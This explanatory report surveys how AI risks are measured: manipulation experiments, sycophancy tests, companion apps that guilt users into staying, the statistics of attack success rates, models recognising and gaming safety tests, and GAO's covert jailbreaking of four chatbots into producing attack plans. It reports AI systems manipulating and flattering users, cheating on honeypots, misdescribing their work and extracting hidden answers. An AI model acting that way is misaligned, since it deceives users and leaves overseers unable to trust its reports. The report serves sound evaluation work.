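| Health: gave up money | 10% | 10% | 11% |

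Gemini had its largest effects in finance. It also changed views on policy, but the differences in donations and in spending on supplements were small enough to be due to chance. Results in India usually differed from those in Britain and the United States, so findings from British or American participants may not hold elsewhere.

To measure propensity, a judge model searched Gemini's replies in the policy experiments for eight manipulative cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning an out-group, making people doubt their surroundings, making them doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies when Gemini was told to use such cues, and in 8.8% when it was given only the covert goal.

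These rates are less exact than they look. The judge matched expert labels on about 95% of clear examples, but it agreed with human raters only 57% of the time on a set of mostly hard cases. On a small sample of those hard cases, experts and laypeople agreed with each other no more often than they would by chance. This is partly because people don't share a clear idea of what counts as an appeal to fear. For example, warning someone that a risky fund could lose a quarter of its value might be manipulation or good advice.

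### Why more cues didn't mean more effect

In the policy experiments, the share of Gemini's replies with manipulative cues more than tripled when it was told to manipulate. Yet the two Gemini groups didn't differ significantly on any of the outcomes. Within individual conversations, appeals to guilt and fear were associated with less change in the direction Gemini was pushing, while maligning an out-group and raising doubts about people's surroundings were associated with more.

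One plausible explanation is that ordinary arguments accounted for most of the persuasion in both groups, and that clumsy appeals to guilt put some people off. Gemini may have appealed to guilt when participants were already resisting, which would make guilt look ineffective however well it worked. Errors by the judge would also make any real relationship look weaker. Akbulut and colleagues didn't randomly vary individual cues or correct for the number of correlations they tested, so these correlations don't show that appeals to fear are harmless.

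Shen and colleagues got a similar result with a different method. They had 1,035 people in the US and UK ask GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing or what to do about loneliness. In some conversations the model had a hidden aim that could harm the user, such as making them dependent on it. In others it had a hidden aim meant to benefit them, or no hidden aim. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

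The researchers then applied existing methods for detecting manipulative or deceptive language to all the conversations. Only one score, a general rating of persuasiveness from 1 to 5, was related to how far people's beliefs moved, and only weakly (a correlation of 0.14). Asking models to predict each person's final rating worked better, with correlations of 0.38 to 0.46 between the predicted and actual changes. But the predictions were off by about 15 points on average, which makes them too inaccurate to replace human participants.

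Shen and colleagues compared the detectors' scores only with the size of the change, not its direction, so someone who turned against the chatbot's advice counted as much as someone who accepted it. They also avoided high-stakes subjects to protect participants, though subtle manipulation may matter most on those subjects. Still, both studies suggest that testers can't estimate efficacy by counting manipulative phrases.

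### The odd result on health

On health, 50% of participants who talked to Gemini when it had only a covert goal became much surer of their view, compared with 58% of those who read the cards. Google's public summary, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), reports that the AI was least effective on health. That is true relative to the cards, but the health cards were significantly better at changing views than the finance or policy cards. The health cards looked like reviews from other users, with remarks about falling asleep in 15 minutes or waking up with brain fog, while the finance cards resembled analysts' opinions.

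Gemini also seems to have been worse at discussing health. When given only a covert goal, it scored 2.8 out of 5 for knowledge in health, compared with 4.1 in finance and 4.3 in policy, and participants found it more repetitive. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that its safeguards on health may have kept it close to its script. The result therefore doesn't show that people are hard to manipulate about their health. When Gemini was told to manipulate, 55% of the people it argued against changed sides, compared with 46% of those who read the cards.

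### What the design can't show

The comparison with cards measures what a conversation adds to one-sided reading. It can't show whether Gemini is more manipulative than a salesperson or a campaigner. In finance, some of the advantage may have come from participants being able to ask questions about an unfamiliar task.

The experiment also had no group in which Gemini argued openly and honestly for one side, so nobody can separate the effect of manipulation from that of good arguments. This is why the researchers call their measure "persuasive efficacy". A group given honest arguments would be the most useful addition to the design.

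Gemini still had a covert goal when the 8.8% rate was measured, so that figure doesn't show how often it manipulates people unprompted. The closest measure of that comes from separate conversations with simulated users, in which Gemini was told to help the user decide and cues appeared in 1.9% of its replies. In the other two conditions, simulated conversations produced higher rates than real ones, 22.3% with a covert goal and 64.5% with instructions to manipulate. The researchers attribute this to differences between real and simulated participants, though they were also able to give the model more aggressive instructions when no real person was involved.

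Finally, participants gave their views straight after the conversation and risked at most a few dollars. Researchers can't ethically put people's savings at risk to test manipulation. King cautions that behaviour in the laboratory doesn't necessarily predict what people do in the real world, and says Google is exploring how to study more sensitive subjects, such as deeply held personal beliefs.

### Larger experiments on persuasion

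Other experiments fill some of these gaps, although they measure persuasion in general. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. Conversations with GPT-4o were 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained. That is substantial for a conversation of about nine minutes, but a test taken immediately afterwards still overstates the lasting change.

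The most persuasive strategy was to supply information. Models told to use facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Some psychological techniques did worse than that basic instruction, and tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average. Training helped more. When the researchers had a small open-weight model draft at least 12 replies each turn and send the one that a second model predicted would be most persuasive, its effect rose from about 6 points to about 9. This made a model small enough to run on a laptop as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o.

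However, the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. This makes rational persuasion harder to tell from manipulation, because a reply full of statistics looks like an appeal to reason even if some of them are false. Google's eight cues might not catch an invented statistic, so testers should check the model's facts as well as looking for appeals to guilt and fear.

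In 2026 some of the same researchers made the comparison with humans that Google's study lacks. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested how far leading models and several groups of people could change someone's mind in a text chat. Compared with a control chat about a neutral subject, randomly chosen members of the public moved opinions by 4.7 points, winners of a persuasion tournament by 7.2, and elite competitive debaters by 8.3. The models moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues, were paid to research them and could win prizes of up to £1,000.

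The models' advantage over human debaters seems to come mostly from speed and volume. The models wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to the length and speed of human replies, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. In another experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

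This is good evidence that models can change behaviour as well as opinions, though not of manipulation, since giving to a children's charity is hardly harmful. But the same speed and volume would be useful to a fraudster.

### Sycophancy

Different tests of sycophancy measure different behaviors. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses three tests. One measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user disagrees, another how often it echoes the user's opinions, and the third how far it protects the user's self-image when criticism is due. A model can do well on one and badly on another, so evaluators should always specify which behavior they measured.

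Social sycophancy, or protecting the user's self-image, is the hardest to test because personal questions rarely have a correct answer. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. In every post they chose, the forum had said yes. The 11 models tested told the user they were not at fault in 51% of these cases on average. The forum's verdicts can be wrong, and its members may be harsher than most people's friends, but disagreement in about half the cases is hard to explain as a difference in taste.

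The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic model or one designed not to be. Those who got the sycophantic model rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its replies as better and trusted it more. The experiment had no group that went without AI, so it is unclear how much of the gap came from flattery and how much from the other model's candour. It also measured intentions, and people may have apologised later anyway. But the results show why satisfaction ratings are a bad way to detect sycophancy. Training on them may make the problem worse, which is one reason researchers worried about the sycophantic GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

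Such experiments are rare. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025), a review of the field, found that researchers mostly measure sycophancy without asking people how they perceive it.

They also tend to test models through the API, while the public mostly uses websites and apps. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, cite a review in which 96% of 113 studies worked mainly through the API. They sent the same quarrels from the forum to four chatbots both ways. The table shows how often the replies were sycophantic, across four measures combined.

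| Chatbot | Through the API | On the website |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 63.6% | 81.6% |
| Claude | 45.4% | 63.8% |
| Gemini | 47.1% | 57.4% |
| DeepSeek | 68.3% | 60.5% |

The websites may add instructions to be warm and supportive, but the study can't establish the cause. The combined rates also include softened criticism, which is sometimes simple politeness.

One of the four measures avoids that objection because the tester doesn't need to decide who was right. Klem and Peters described the same quarrel from each person's side and counted the model as sycophantic if it cleared both of them. DeepSeek did this 82.3% of the time through the API and 43.0% on its website, while ChatGPT's rate was 24 points higher on its website than through the API. However, the models had to choose between two verdicts, so they couldn't answer that both people had behaved reasonably.

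### Companion chatbots

Google's experiments do not cover companion chatbots, which play a friend or partner. Manipulation is likely in these products because their makers earn more when users stay, and some of those users are lonely.

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) describes a test of six AI companion apps. A GPT model chatted with each companion for four exchanges and then said goodbye, for example by saying it was time to log off. Researchers collected 1,200 responses to these goodbyes and sorted the manipulative ones into six types. Some companions implied that the user was hurting them by leaving, some pressed the user with questions, and others carried on as if the user hadn't said goodbye.

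The test is well designed because the user clearly wants to leave and the company has a commercial interest in keeping them, so testers don't have to guess whether staying would be good for the user. But a four-message conversation with a simulated user is very different from a relationship of several months. A companion that has learned what its user fears may have better ways of keeping them than asking one more question, and a short test would not find those methods.

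### When developers treat manipulation as a severe risk

In September 2025 Google DeepMind added manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, the policy that sets out which capabilities would call for extra precautions. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, say a model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, and severe harm could reasonably be expected to result. Before releasing a model that reaches a threshold of this kind, Google reviews whether it has reduced the risk to a manageable level. Google says the addition builds on its earlier research into how AI can manipulate people, though King still calls the threshold exploratory.

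OpenAI, by contrast, had dropped persuasion from its equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, five months earlier, in April 2025. Persuasion had been one of the four risks in the original version. The revised framework concentrates on severe risks that are measurable, new, and either immediate or irreversible. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its rules for how models should behave, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

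There is a reasonable case for OpenAI's approach. Whether persuasion does harm depends heavily on who uses it and for what, and a developer can learn more about that from actual use than from an experiment with supplements. Google's threshold is also hard to apply, because there is no established way to use a $3 donation in a study to estimate severe harm in the world.

But the largest persuasion experiments were published after OpenAI's decision, and they strengthen the case for testing before release. They showed that the effects are measurable, that some last at least a month, and that cheap methods can increase them. Developers also can't monitor copies of open-weight models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, that people run on their own computers.

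## How much a result proves

Google's judge model often rated hard cases of manipulation differently than people did. Every kind of adversarial testing has a version of this problem, because an attack success rate depends on who or what decides which answers were harmful.

### Scoring the answers

Wan and colleagues applied their eight scoring methods to 1,040 answers from two of Meta's models, Llama-2 and Llama-3, after attacking both in the same way. The methods agreed unanimously on 928 answers, nearly all of them harmless. They disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 answers that a human annotator counted as successful attacks, and so on most of the answers that determine the attack success rate.

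The graders disagreed enough to reverse a comparison between Llama-2 and Llama-3. A classifier from the HarmBench test set gave Llama-2 the higher attack success rate (4.4% against 1.9%), while OpenAI's moderation filter gave Llama-3 the higher rate (7.7% against 3.5%). The human annotator found little difference. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 successful attacks on Llama-3, mostly requests for fake news or fake reviews. OpenAI's filter processed the answers without the requests. It flagged 32 apparent refusals, usually because they mentioned the bomb or weapon the model was refusing to help with.

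The success rate also depends on the cutoff used. One judge model scored the answers from 1 to 5. The rate was 4.6% when scores of 3 or more counted as successes, and 1.3% when only 5s did. Researchers use both cutoffs.

Some of the disagreement is about what "success" means. A scorer can ask whether the model did what the attacker wanted, or whether the answer could plausibly hurt anyone. Wan and colleagues' annotator counted answers about weapons and hacking if they gave steps, even steps that wouldn't work, but counted fake news only if it was believable enough to do damage. That seems sensible, but there was only one annotator, and another careful person could draw the line elsewhere.

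Capability tests have a similar problem when the model cheats. METR (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol a set of software tasks and found that the result depended heavily on how the testers detected and treated cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Counting this as a success would overstate the model's programming ability, but counting it as a failure might understate it, since the model might have solved the task honestly if it had been unable to cheat.

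### How a judge's errors distort the rate

FAR.AI's automated scorers flagged 2.3% of harmless answers and missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks. If a model gives harmful help half the time, a scorer with those error rates would catch 76.4% of the harmful answers and wrongly flag 2.3% of the others, for a measured rate of about 39%. If the model gives harmful help only 1% of the time, the measured rate would be about 3%, and three-quarters of the flagged answers would be harmless.

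A tester who knows the error rates can correct for them. If the judge reports a rate *a*, misses a share *m* of the harmful answers and wrongly flags a share *f* of the harmless ones, the true rate is

(*a* − *f*) / (1 − *m* − *f*).

This correction works well for a badly guarded model but poorly for a well-guarded one. In the 1% example, raising the assumed *f* from 2.3% to 2.8% cuts the corrected rate from 1% to about 0.3%, and few testers know their judge's error rate that precisely. This is another reason to have people check every flagged answer and a sample of the rest.

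### When two rates can be compared

Alexandra Chouldechova and colleagues used measurement theory to ask when attack success rates can support a comparison between systems. Kaur (2026) reports in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that they concluded the conditions are rarely met. They think a comparison is unwarranted if two studies define success differently.

Kaur adds that a harm rate depends not only on the model but also on the attack method, the scoring rule, the assumed attacker and how the testers collected answers. So Scale AI's 44% for the leading open-weight model and Arena's 15% average for open-weight agents don't show that chatbots are more dangerous than agents.

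Even when two models are given the same test, detecting a small difference between them takes many prompts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between harm rates of 0.5% and 1%, a tester needs about 3,700 prompts per model. With AdvBench, a widely used public set of 520 harmful prompts, the tester would detect it less than a quarter of the time.

Large differences are safer to rely on. Wan and colleagues also altered the models' internal workings to stop them from refusing. By all eight scoring methods, this worked far more often than attacking through the prompt, although the gap ranged from 58 to 91 percentage points depending on the method.

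### What a clean result is worth

Suppose a tester sends a model 520 harmful prompts and gets no harmful answers. To judge how reassuring this is, Kaur compares the possibility that the model gives harmful answers to such prompts at a worrying rate, *p*, with the possibility that it does so at a lower, acceptable rate, *rp*. If *r* is 0.5, the acceptable rate is half the worrying one.

Assume for now that the prompts are independent. A model with the worrying rate has a probability of (1 − *p*)^*n* of getting through *n* prompts without a failure. For a model with the acceptable rate, the probability is (1 − *rp*)^*n*. A clean result therefore multiplies the odds of the worrying possibility by

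[(1 − *p*) / (1 − *rp*)]^*n*.

With 520 prompts, *r* = 0.5 and a worrying rate of 1%, the likelihood ratio is (0.99 / 0.995)^520, or about 0.07. A reader who had thought the two possibilities equally likely should now give the worrying one a probability of about 7%, which is a substantial change for a fairly small test.

If the worrying rate is 0.1%, the factor is only 0.77, and the same reader should go from 50% to about 44%. The test barely helps because a model that fails once in 1,000 prompts would answer 520 prompts without failing about 59% of the time.

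Testers often use a simpler standard, which is to rule out a particular harm rate at the 5% level. This means running enough trials that a model with that rate would have less than a 5% chance of passing them all. For a rate of 1%, they need

0.99^*n* < 0.05, so *n* > ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1,

which means 299 clean trials. This standard is easy to misread. The 5% is the chance that a model with a 1% harm rate would pass, which is different from the chance that a model that has passed is unsafe.

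When failures are rare, the number of trials needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one is about 3 divided by the failure rate. If a test finds no failures, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives an approximate upper limit on the rate. Zero failures in 520 prompts rules out harm rates above about 0.57%, or one in 174, with 95% confidence. A developer could publish that limit instead of saying only that it observed no failures.

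How strong the evidence should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. If a regulator thinks releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as needlessly delaying a safe one, the regulator should approve a model only if the odds that it is unsafe are 1 to 100 or lower. If the odds were even before testing, the test must lower them by a factor of at least 100. The table gives the number of clean trials that Kaur calculates for this standard and weaker ones. Where the number depends on the acceptable rate, that rate is set at half the worrying one.

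| What the clean result should do | Worrying rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds of the worrying rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Rule out the worrying rate at the 5% level | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Cut the odds to a tenth | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cut the odds to a hundredth | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

### Why rare catastrophes are different

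Ruling out a harm that is ten times rarer takes about ten times as many trials. Kaur uses 100,000 independent prompts as the practical upper limit. A clean result from a test of that size cuts the odds by less than half if the worrying rate is below about one in 72,000.

For most harms, a rate that low would be tolerable. But if people sent a chatbot a million requests a year for help with biological weapons, a failure rate of one in 100,000 would still mean ten harmful answers, and one might be enough. Kaur doesn't claim that any kind of weapons advice is this rare, because nobody has measured the rates well. If some kind is, the developer needs other evidence that the model is safe. An obvious option is to test what the model can do with its safeguards off, since a model that can't work out how to make a weapon can't explain it to anyone.

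The figures in the table are also optimistic, because prompts in real test sets are rarely independent. Test writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (*s* − 1)*ρ*, where *s* is the number of prompts in each family and *ρ* is the correlation between answers within a family. If AdvBench's 520 prompts came in families of ten with a correlation of 0.1, the divisor would be 1.9 and the set would be equivalent to roughly 274 independent prompts, too few to rule out a 1% rate.

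If the judge misses 23.6% of harmful answers, as FAR.AI's did, ruling out a 1% rate of harmful answers takes 391 clean trials instead of the 299 needed with a perfect judge, even if people have removed all the false alarms.

Readers also need to know what the testers counted. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported that 4 of 328 prompts drew a response more harmful than a standard refusal. But the model answered each prompt five times, and the card didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Kaur points out that the missing figure is the one that matters to users, because they receive responses.

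Finally, a clean result applies only to the kind of prompt tested. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real messages to chatbots and found that the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real messages. Most of the real users weren't attempting an attack, so the test prompts could still be close to what criminals send, but testers who assume this should give a reason.

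### What one failure proves

Suppose that the 520 prompts draw one harmful answer instead of none. This can be good news about how common the harm is. A model with a 1% harm rate would be expected to fail about five times, and one with a 0.5% rate two or three times. A single failure fits the lower rate better, and it multiplies the odds of the higher one by about 0.15. The general formula is

(1/*r*) × [(1 − *p*) / (1 − *rp*)]^(*n* − 1).

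If the choice is between rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, one failure favors the higher rate by a factor of 1.54, which is weak evidence. In either case, one failure is not overwhelming evidence of a high rate.

A single failure is very strong evidence that a model is capable of the behaviour. According to Kaur, it multiplies the odds that the model is capable by 1/*ε*, where *ε* is the probability that the testers would have reported such a failure from an incapable model. If *ε* is 1%, the odds are multiplied by 100. No number of clean trials provides comparable evidence of incapability, because a model that does something extremely rarely will pass almost as often as one that never does it.

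*ε* depends on how carefully the testers worked. A cropped screenshot might come from a different model or leave out an instruction to play a villain. A judge model may have marked confident-sounding nonsense as a working recipe. Testers can reduce these risks by reproducing the failure from the start, publishing the model version and settings, and asking a specialist to check the answer.

Even a reproduced failure doesn't show how common the behaviour is. The same transcript could come from someone who searched through 10,000 conversations for one bad answer or from someone who got it on the first attempt. A reproduced failure also doesn't show uplift, the extra help a model gives beyond what other sources provide. GAO's covert test, for example, had no comparison group using only a search engine.

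Developers shouldn't dismiss a failure just because it is rare, since a person who gets complete and correct instructions for a weapon from the model needs them only once.

### Attacks that work on every model

An attack success rate measures how often an attack works on the model under test. To judge the model's safety from this rate, a reader also needs to know how often the attack would work on an acceptably safe model. This requires a definition of "acceptably safe", which might mean that the model gives no serious uplift or that its safeguards stop everyone except a few experts.

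The table shows how one attempt changes the odds that a model is unsafe. Kaur chose the attack rates to illustrate the argument, and they don't describe real attacks.

| How often the attack works | Odds if it succeeds | Odds if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time on unsafe models, 10% on safe ones | Multiplied by 9 | Multiplied by 0.11 |
| 90% on unsafe models, 85% on safe ones | Multiplied by 1.06 | Multiplied by 0.67 |
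| 90% on both | Unchanged | Unchanged |

All three attacks have the same high success rate against unsafe models, but only the one in the top row reliably distinguishes unsafe models from safe ones. Altering an open-weight model so that it stops refusing is a real example of an attack that distinguishes them poorly. It worked most of the time on both models that Wan and colleagues tested, so it can't show which one has better refusal training.

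This is also a reason to use skilled attackers. One failed attempt with the attack in the top row provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts from a fixed test set with a worrying rate of 0.1%. An attempt here means a whole campaign, so an expert who sends 100 messages, each based on the last reply, has made one independent attempt. Counting the messages as 100 attempts would make a clean result look far stronger than it is.

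Testers can estimate how often an attack works on unsafe models by trying it on a model known to have the targeted weakness. Kaur says that developers routinely build such models but almost never report the results. Without those results, readers can't tell whether an attack failed because the safeguards were good or because the attack was bad. The success rate on safe models is even harder to estimate, because testers first have to establish that a model is safe.

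### When the model recognises the test

All these calculations assume that a model behaves in a test as it does with real users, an assumption that is getting weaker. In June 2026, Neo Research, a Singapore laboratory, tested models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu in fictional scenarios that threatened the model's goals or continued operation. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness (recognizing that they are being tested) to near the American level within a few months. According to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026), Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 60% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored nearly 80%.

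A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour, so these percentages don't show how misleading the tests were. But *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk about older models, gives direct evidence that awareness can affect behaviour. It describes an experiment that removed the parts of a model's reasoning in which the model recognised a test. Covert misbehaviour then increased, so recognising the test had apparently been making the model look better.

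OpenAI found the opposite pattern in November 2026. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied six models doing long tasks as agents. During each task, the agent came across something like a warning or a restriction and had to decide how to respond. All six models had lower success rates in safety tests than on comparable decisions in real use.

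They then varied what they told the agents. Telling them that they were being evaluated made no significant difference. Stating the test's correct purpose raised the success rate substantially, while stating a wrong purpose lowered it. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrong. *AI Safety Scores Measure the Exam, Not the Agent*, an account of the study by the consultancy SEIKOURI, reports that GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded 92% of the time when told that the test was about respecting warnings, but 18% of the time when told that the same test was about resisting prompt injection.

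The likely explanation is that an agent that thinks the testers are trying to trick it with planted instructions has a reason to ignore a genuine warning. In that case, the agent has mistaken what is being tested and isn't hiding bad behaviour.

The comparison with real use is the weaker half of the study, because the real situations may have been easier in ways the researchers didn't notice. The experiment with stated purposes avoids this problem because the test stayed the same.

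A week later, an informal experiment gave a more worrying result. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2 on a "honeypot", a task designed to tempt a model into cheating. The model took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line to the instructions saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line made little difference to Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%.

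This is much weaker evidence than OpenAI's. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. It tested one added line, chosen because it had seemed the most revealing in earlier work, and the published comparison covers one honeypot. The two findings may also be compatible. The added line mentioned a benchmark and also said what it measured, and OpenAI found that stating the purpose is what changes behaviour.

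The experiment still gives good reason to distrust low cheating rates. Across a larger set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated in only about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next most honest model. But it also cheated on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws. In some honeypot runs it misdescribed its solutions, and peralice at first believed it and assumed the grader had made a mistake. Fable 5.2 may have become better at avoiding obvious traps without becoming much more honest elsewhere.

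Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 reports that evaluation awareness scored high in 43% of the transcripts from its automated behaviour tests, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. A high score means that the model's internal activity linked the awareness to a choice it made. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that the card offers little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed, or whether it got better or worse. Without a better estimate, readers don't know how to adjust the test results for awareness.

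A capability score can also be misleading if the model recognises the test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes a test of how well models find obscure information on the web. In some cases, Claude worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers. A correct answer obtained this way shows considerable ability, but not at finding obscure information.

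### What testers do about it

The most direct remedy is to build tests from real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI describes taking recent conversations, removing identifying details, keeping the opening of each, and having an unreleased model continue from there. The openings look realistic because they come from actual use. They also contain requests that nobody designing a test would have thought of, which OpenAI cites as another advantage over tests written with particular failures in mind.

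Outside testers don't have access to users' conversations with OpenAI's models. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) examines whether testers could use public collections of chats instead. These collections could be especially useful to governments and independent researchers, who otherwise have to rely on the developer's account of how its model behaves in use.

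Testers can also examine what models did in real work instead of simulating it. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) used judge models to search 8,600 real sessions with coding agents for two kinds of misconduct, overselling results and weakening oversight. About 1.9% of the sessions in a public collection contained a severe case of weakened oversight, compared with 0.0% of Transluce's own sessions, so even a rate from real use depends on whose sessions are examined. Zhang also warns against using these figures to compare models, because each model had a different set of tasks.

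Testers who have real conversations to study still need artificial attacks to cover rare harms and new uses. Most people never ask a chatbot about nerve agents, so even a huge random sample would contain few such requests. Old conversations may also not include what users will try once they discover what a new model can do.

Testers who have to use an artificial scenario can make it more realistic, read the model's reasoning for signs that it has recognised the test, and run the scenario again with a different stated purpose. If the results change a lot, they should report the whole range. Reading the reasoning works only while people can understand it, and IAPS's policy brief *Evaluation Awareness* recommends that governments make sure it stays readable. The brief also calls for better access for outside testers and stronger safeguards after release, which would help if a model had fooled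 its testers.

No single method is enough. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes a combination of fixed tests, simulated deployment, monitoring during training and use, and deliberate attempts to provoke misbehaviour. When these methods disagree, the most useful response is to find out why, as Hsu and Arnesen did, before averaging any results.

### A checklist for reading a published result

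Many published results leave out basic facts needed to interpret them. In a preliminary review of nine public documents about leading models, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with exact counts of both failures and trials.

1. **What is the claim about?** A test may show that a behaviour is possible, how often it happens, or whether it helps anyone do harm. Be wary if the headline makes a different claim from the one that was tested.
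2. **What counted as a failure?** Look for a definition and an example of a borderline answer. Without them, don't compare the rate with anyone else's.
3. **Who scored the answers, and how often were they wrong?** A single accuracy figure isn't enough, because missed harms and false alarms have different effects.
4. **How many failures were there, and in how many independent trials?** If there were none, divide 3 by the number of trials to get the highest rate that the result leaves open. Near-identical prompts push that limit up.
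5. **Could the attacker keep trying?** A rate for single attempts can greatly understate the danger from someone persistent.
6. **Which version did the testers use?** Check whether it had the same safeguards as the product that the public gets, and whether the developer has changed it since.
7. **How hard did the testers look?** Their skill, time, access and instructions matter most when they found nothing.
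8. **Did the same attacks work on a model known to be weak?** If nobody checked, a clean result may only mean that the attacks were bad. If they work on every model, they say little about this one.
9. **Could the model have recognised the test?** Look for an estimate of how much this changed its behaviour, and in which direction. The number of times it mentioned being tested isn't a substitute.
10. **Who could have stopped or changed the report?** METR's summary of its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation opens by saying that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve it. That doesn't make the findings wrong, but a reader should know it.

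## What testing has found after release

A model tested thoroughly before launch may still need testing afterward, because far more people will use it, and in ways the testers didn't. Suppose a chatbot does something dangerous in one conversation in a million. Testers who hold 10,000 conversations before release have about a 1% chance of seeing it. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. If each had one conversation a week, the dangerous behavior would occur about 500 times a week.

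Some of those people are attackers, and a few are highly skilled. None of FAR.AI's 1,500 fixed attacks was a universal jailbreak against GPT-5.6 Sol, but *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reports that someone has found one that gets the model to help with cyberattacks. Gleave runs FAR.AI. The paper also cites reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks.

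Many fixed tests send a single message, but after release a user can talk to the model for hours or come back every day for months. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

Developers also change their models after release. They may give a model a memory, or let it browse the web and send emails, and tests of the original version can't cover what it might do with these new abilities. They may also adjust a model without changing its name, so outsiders can't easily tell that a test result from March describes a version no longer available in June.

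Developers told GAO that they monitor how people use their models after release to catch misuse, and one said it restricts users who break its rules. But monitoring works best for problems that a developer already knows to look for, and the response may come too late.

### GAO's covert tests

GAO tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok after Senator Maggie Hassan asked how people could misuse commercial AI to threaten national security and damage the economy. With experts' advice, GAO chose two scenarios, a bombing intended to kill many people and an attack on the electrical grid intended to cause economic harm. It randomly assigned two chatbots to each scenario. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that GAO tested each chatbot once. GAO did not say which chatbot produced which plan.

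*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's commentary on the full report, describes the procedure. The investigators posed as ordinary people who knew little about AI. They started with ready-made prompts from the US standards agency NIST, the nonprofit research organisation MITRE and academic studies. When these failed on all four chatbots, the investigators improvised, basing each message on the chatbot's last answer, and got past the safeguards every time. GAO had decided in advance to end each test once the chatbot produced potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without any, and every test took less than 12.

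The ready-made prompts failed, so a tester who had used only those could have reported that all four chatbots were safe. The developers may well have trained their models on similar prompts, since anyone can read the published ones.

Counting refusals would also have made the chatbots look good. Brinsa reports that OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses to the investigators and judged that three, less than 1%, fell short of its current policies. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) quotes GAO's Kevin Walsh on a similar tally, in which one company looked at more than 300 prompts and described a third of the responses as benign, a third as refusals and a third as attempts to steer the user towards something less harmful. Walsh replied that the investigators had still got the information they were after. They could collect a plan in pieces,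 and many of the pieces might look acceptable alone, which is why Scale AI's graders score whole conversations.

GAO checked the plans unusually well. Its investigators consulted a bomb squad commander and an official from an association of electric companies, visited suggested locations, and photographed suggested materials. They built nothing, and GAO says it could not verify every step. They also found mistakes, including one case in which the chatbot put roads in the wrong place, according to Mascaro (2026), in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*. GAO called information viable if someone could probably carry out a plan based on it, which is a lower standard than requiring the attack to succeed.

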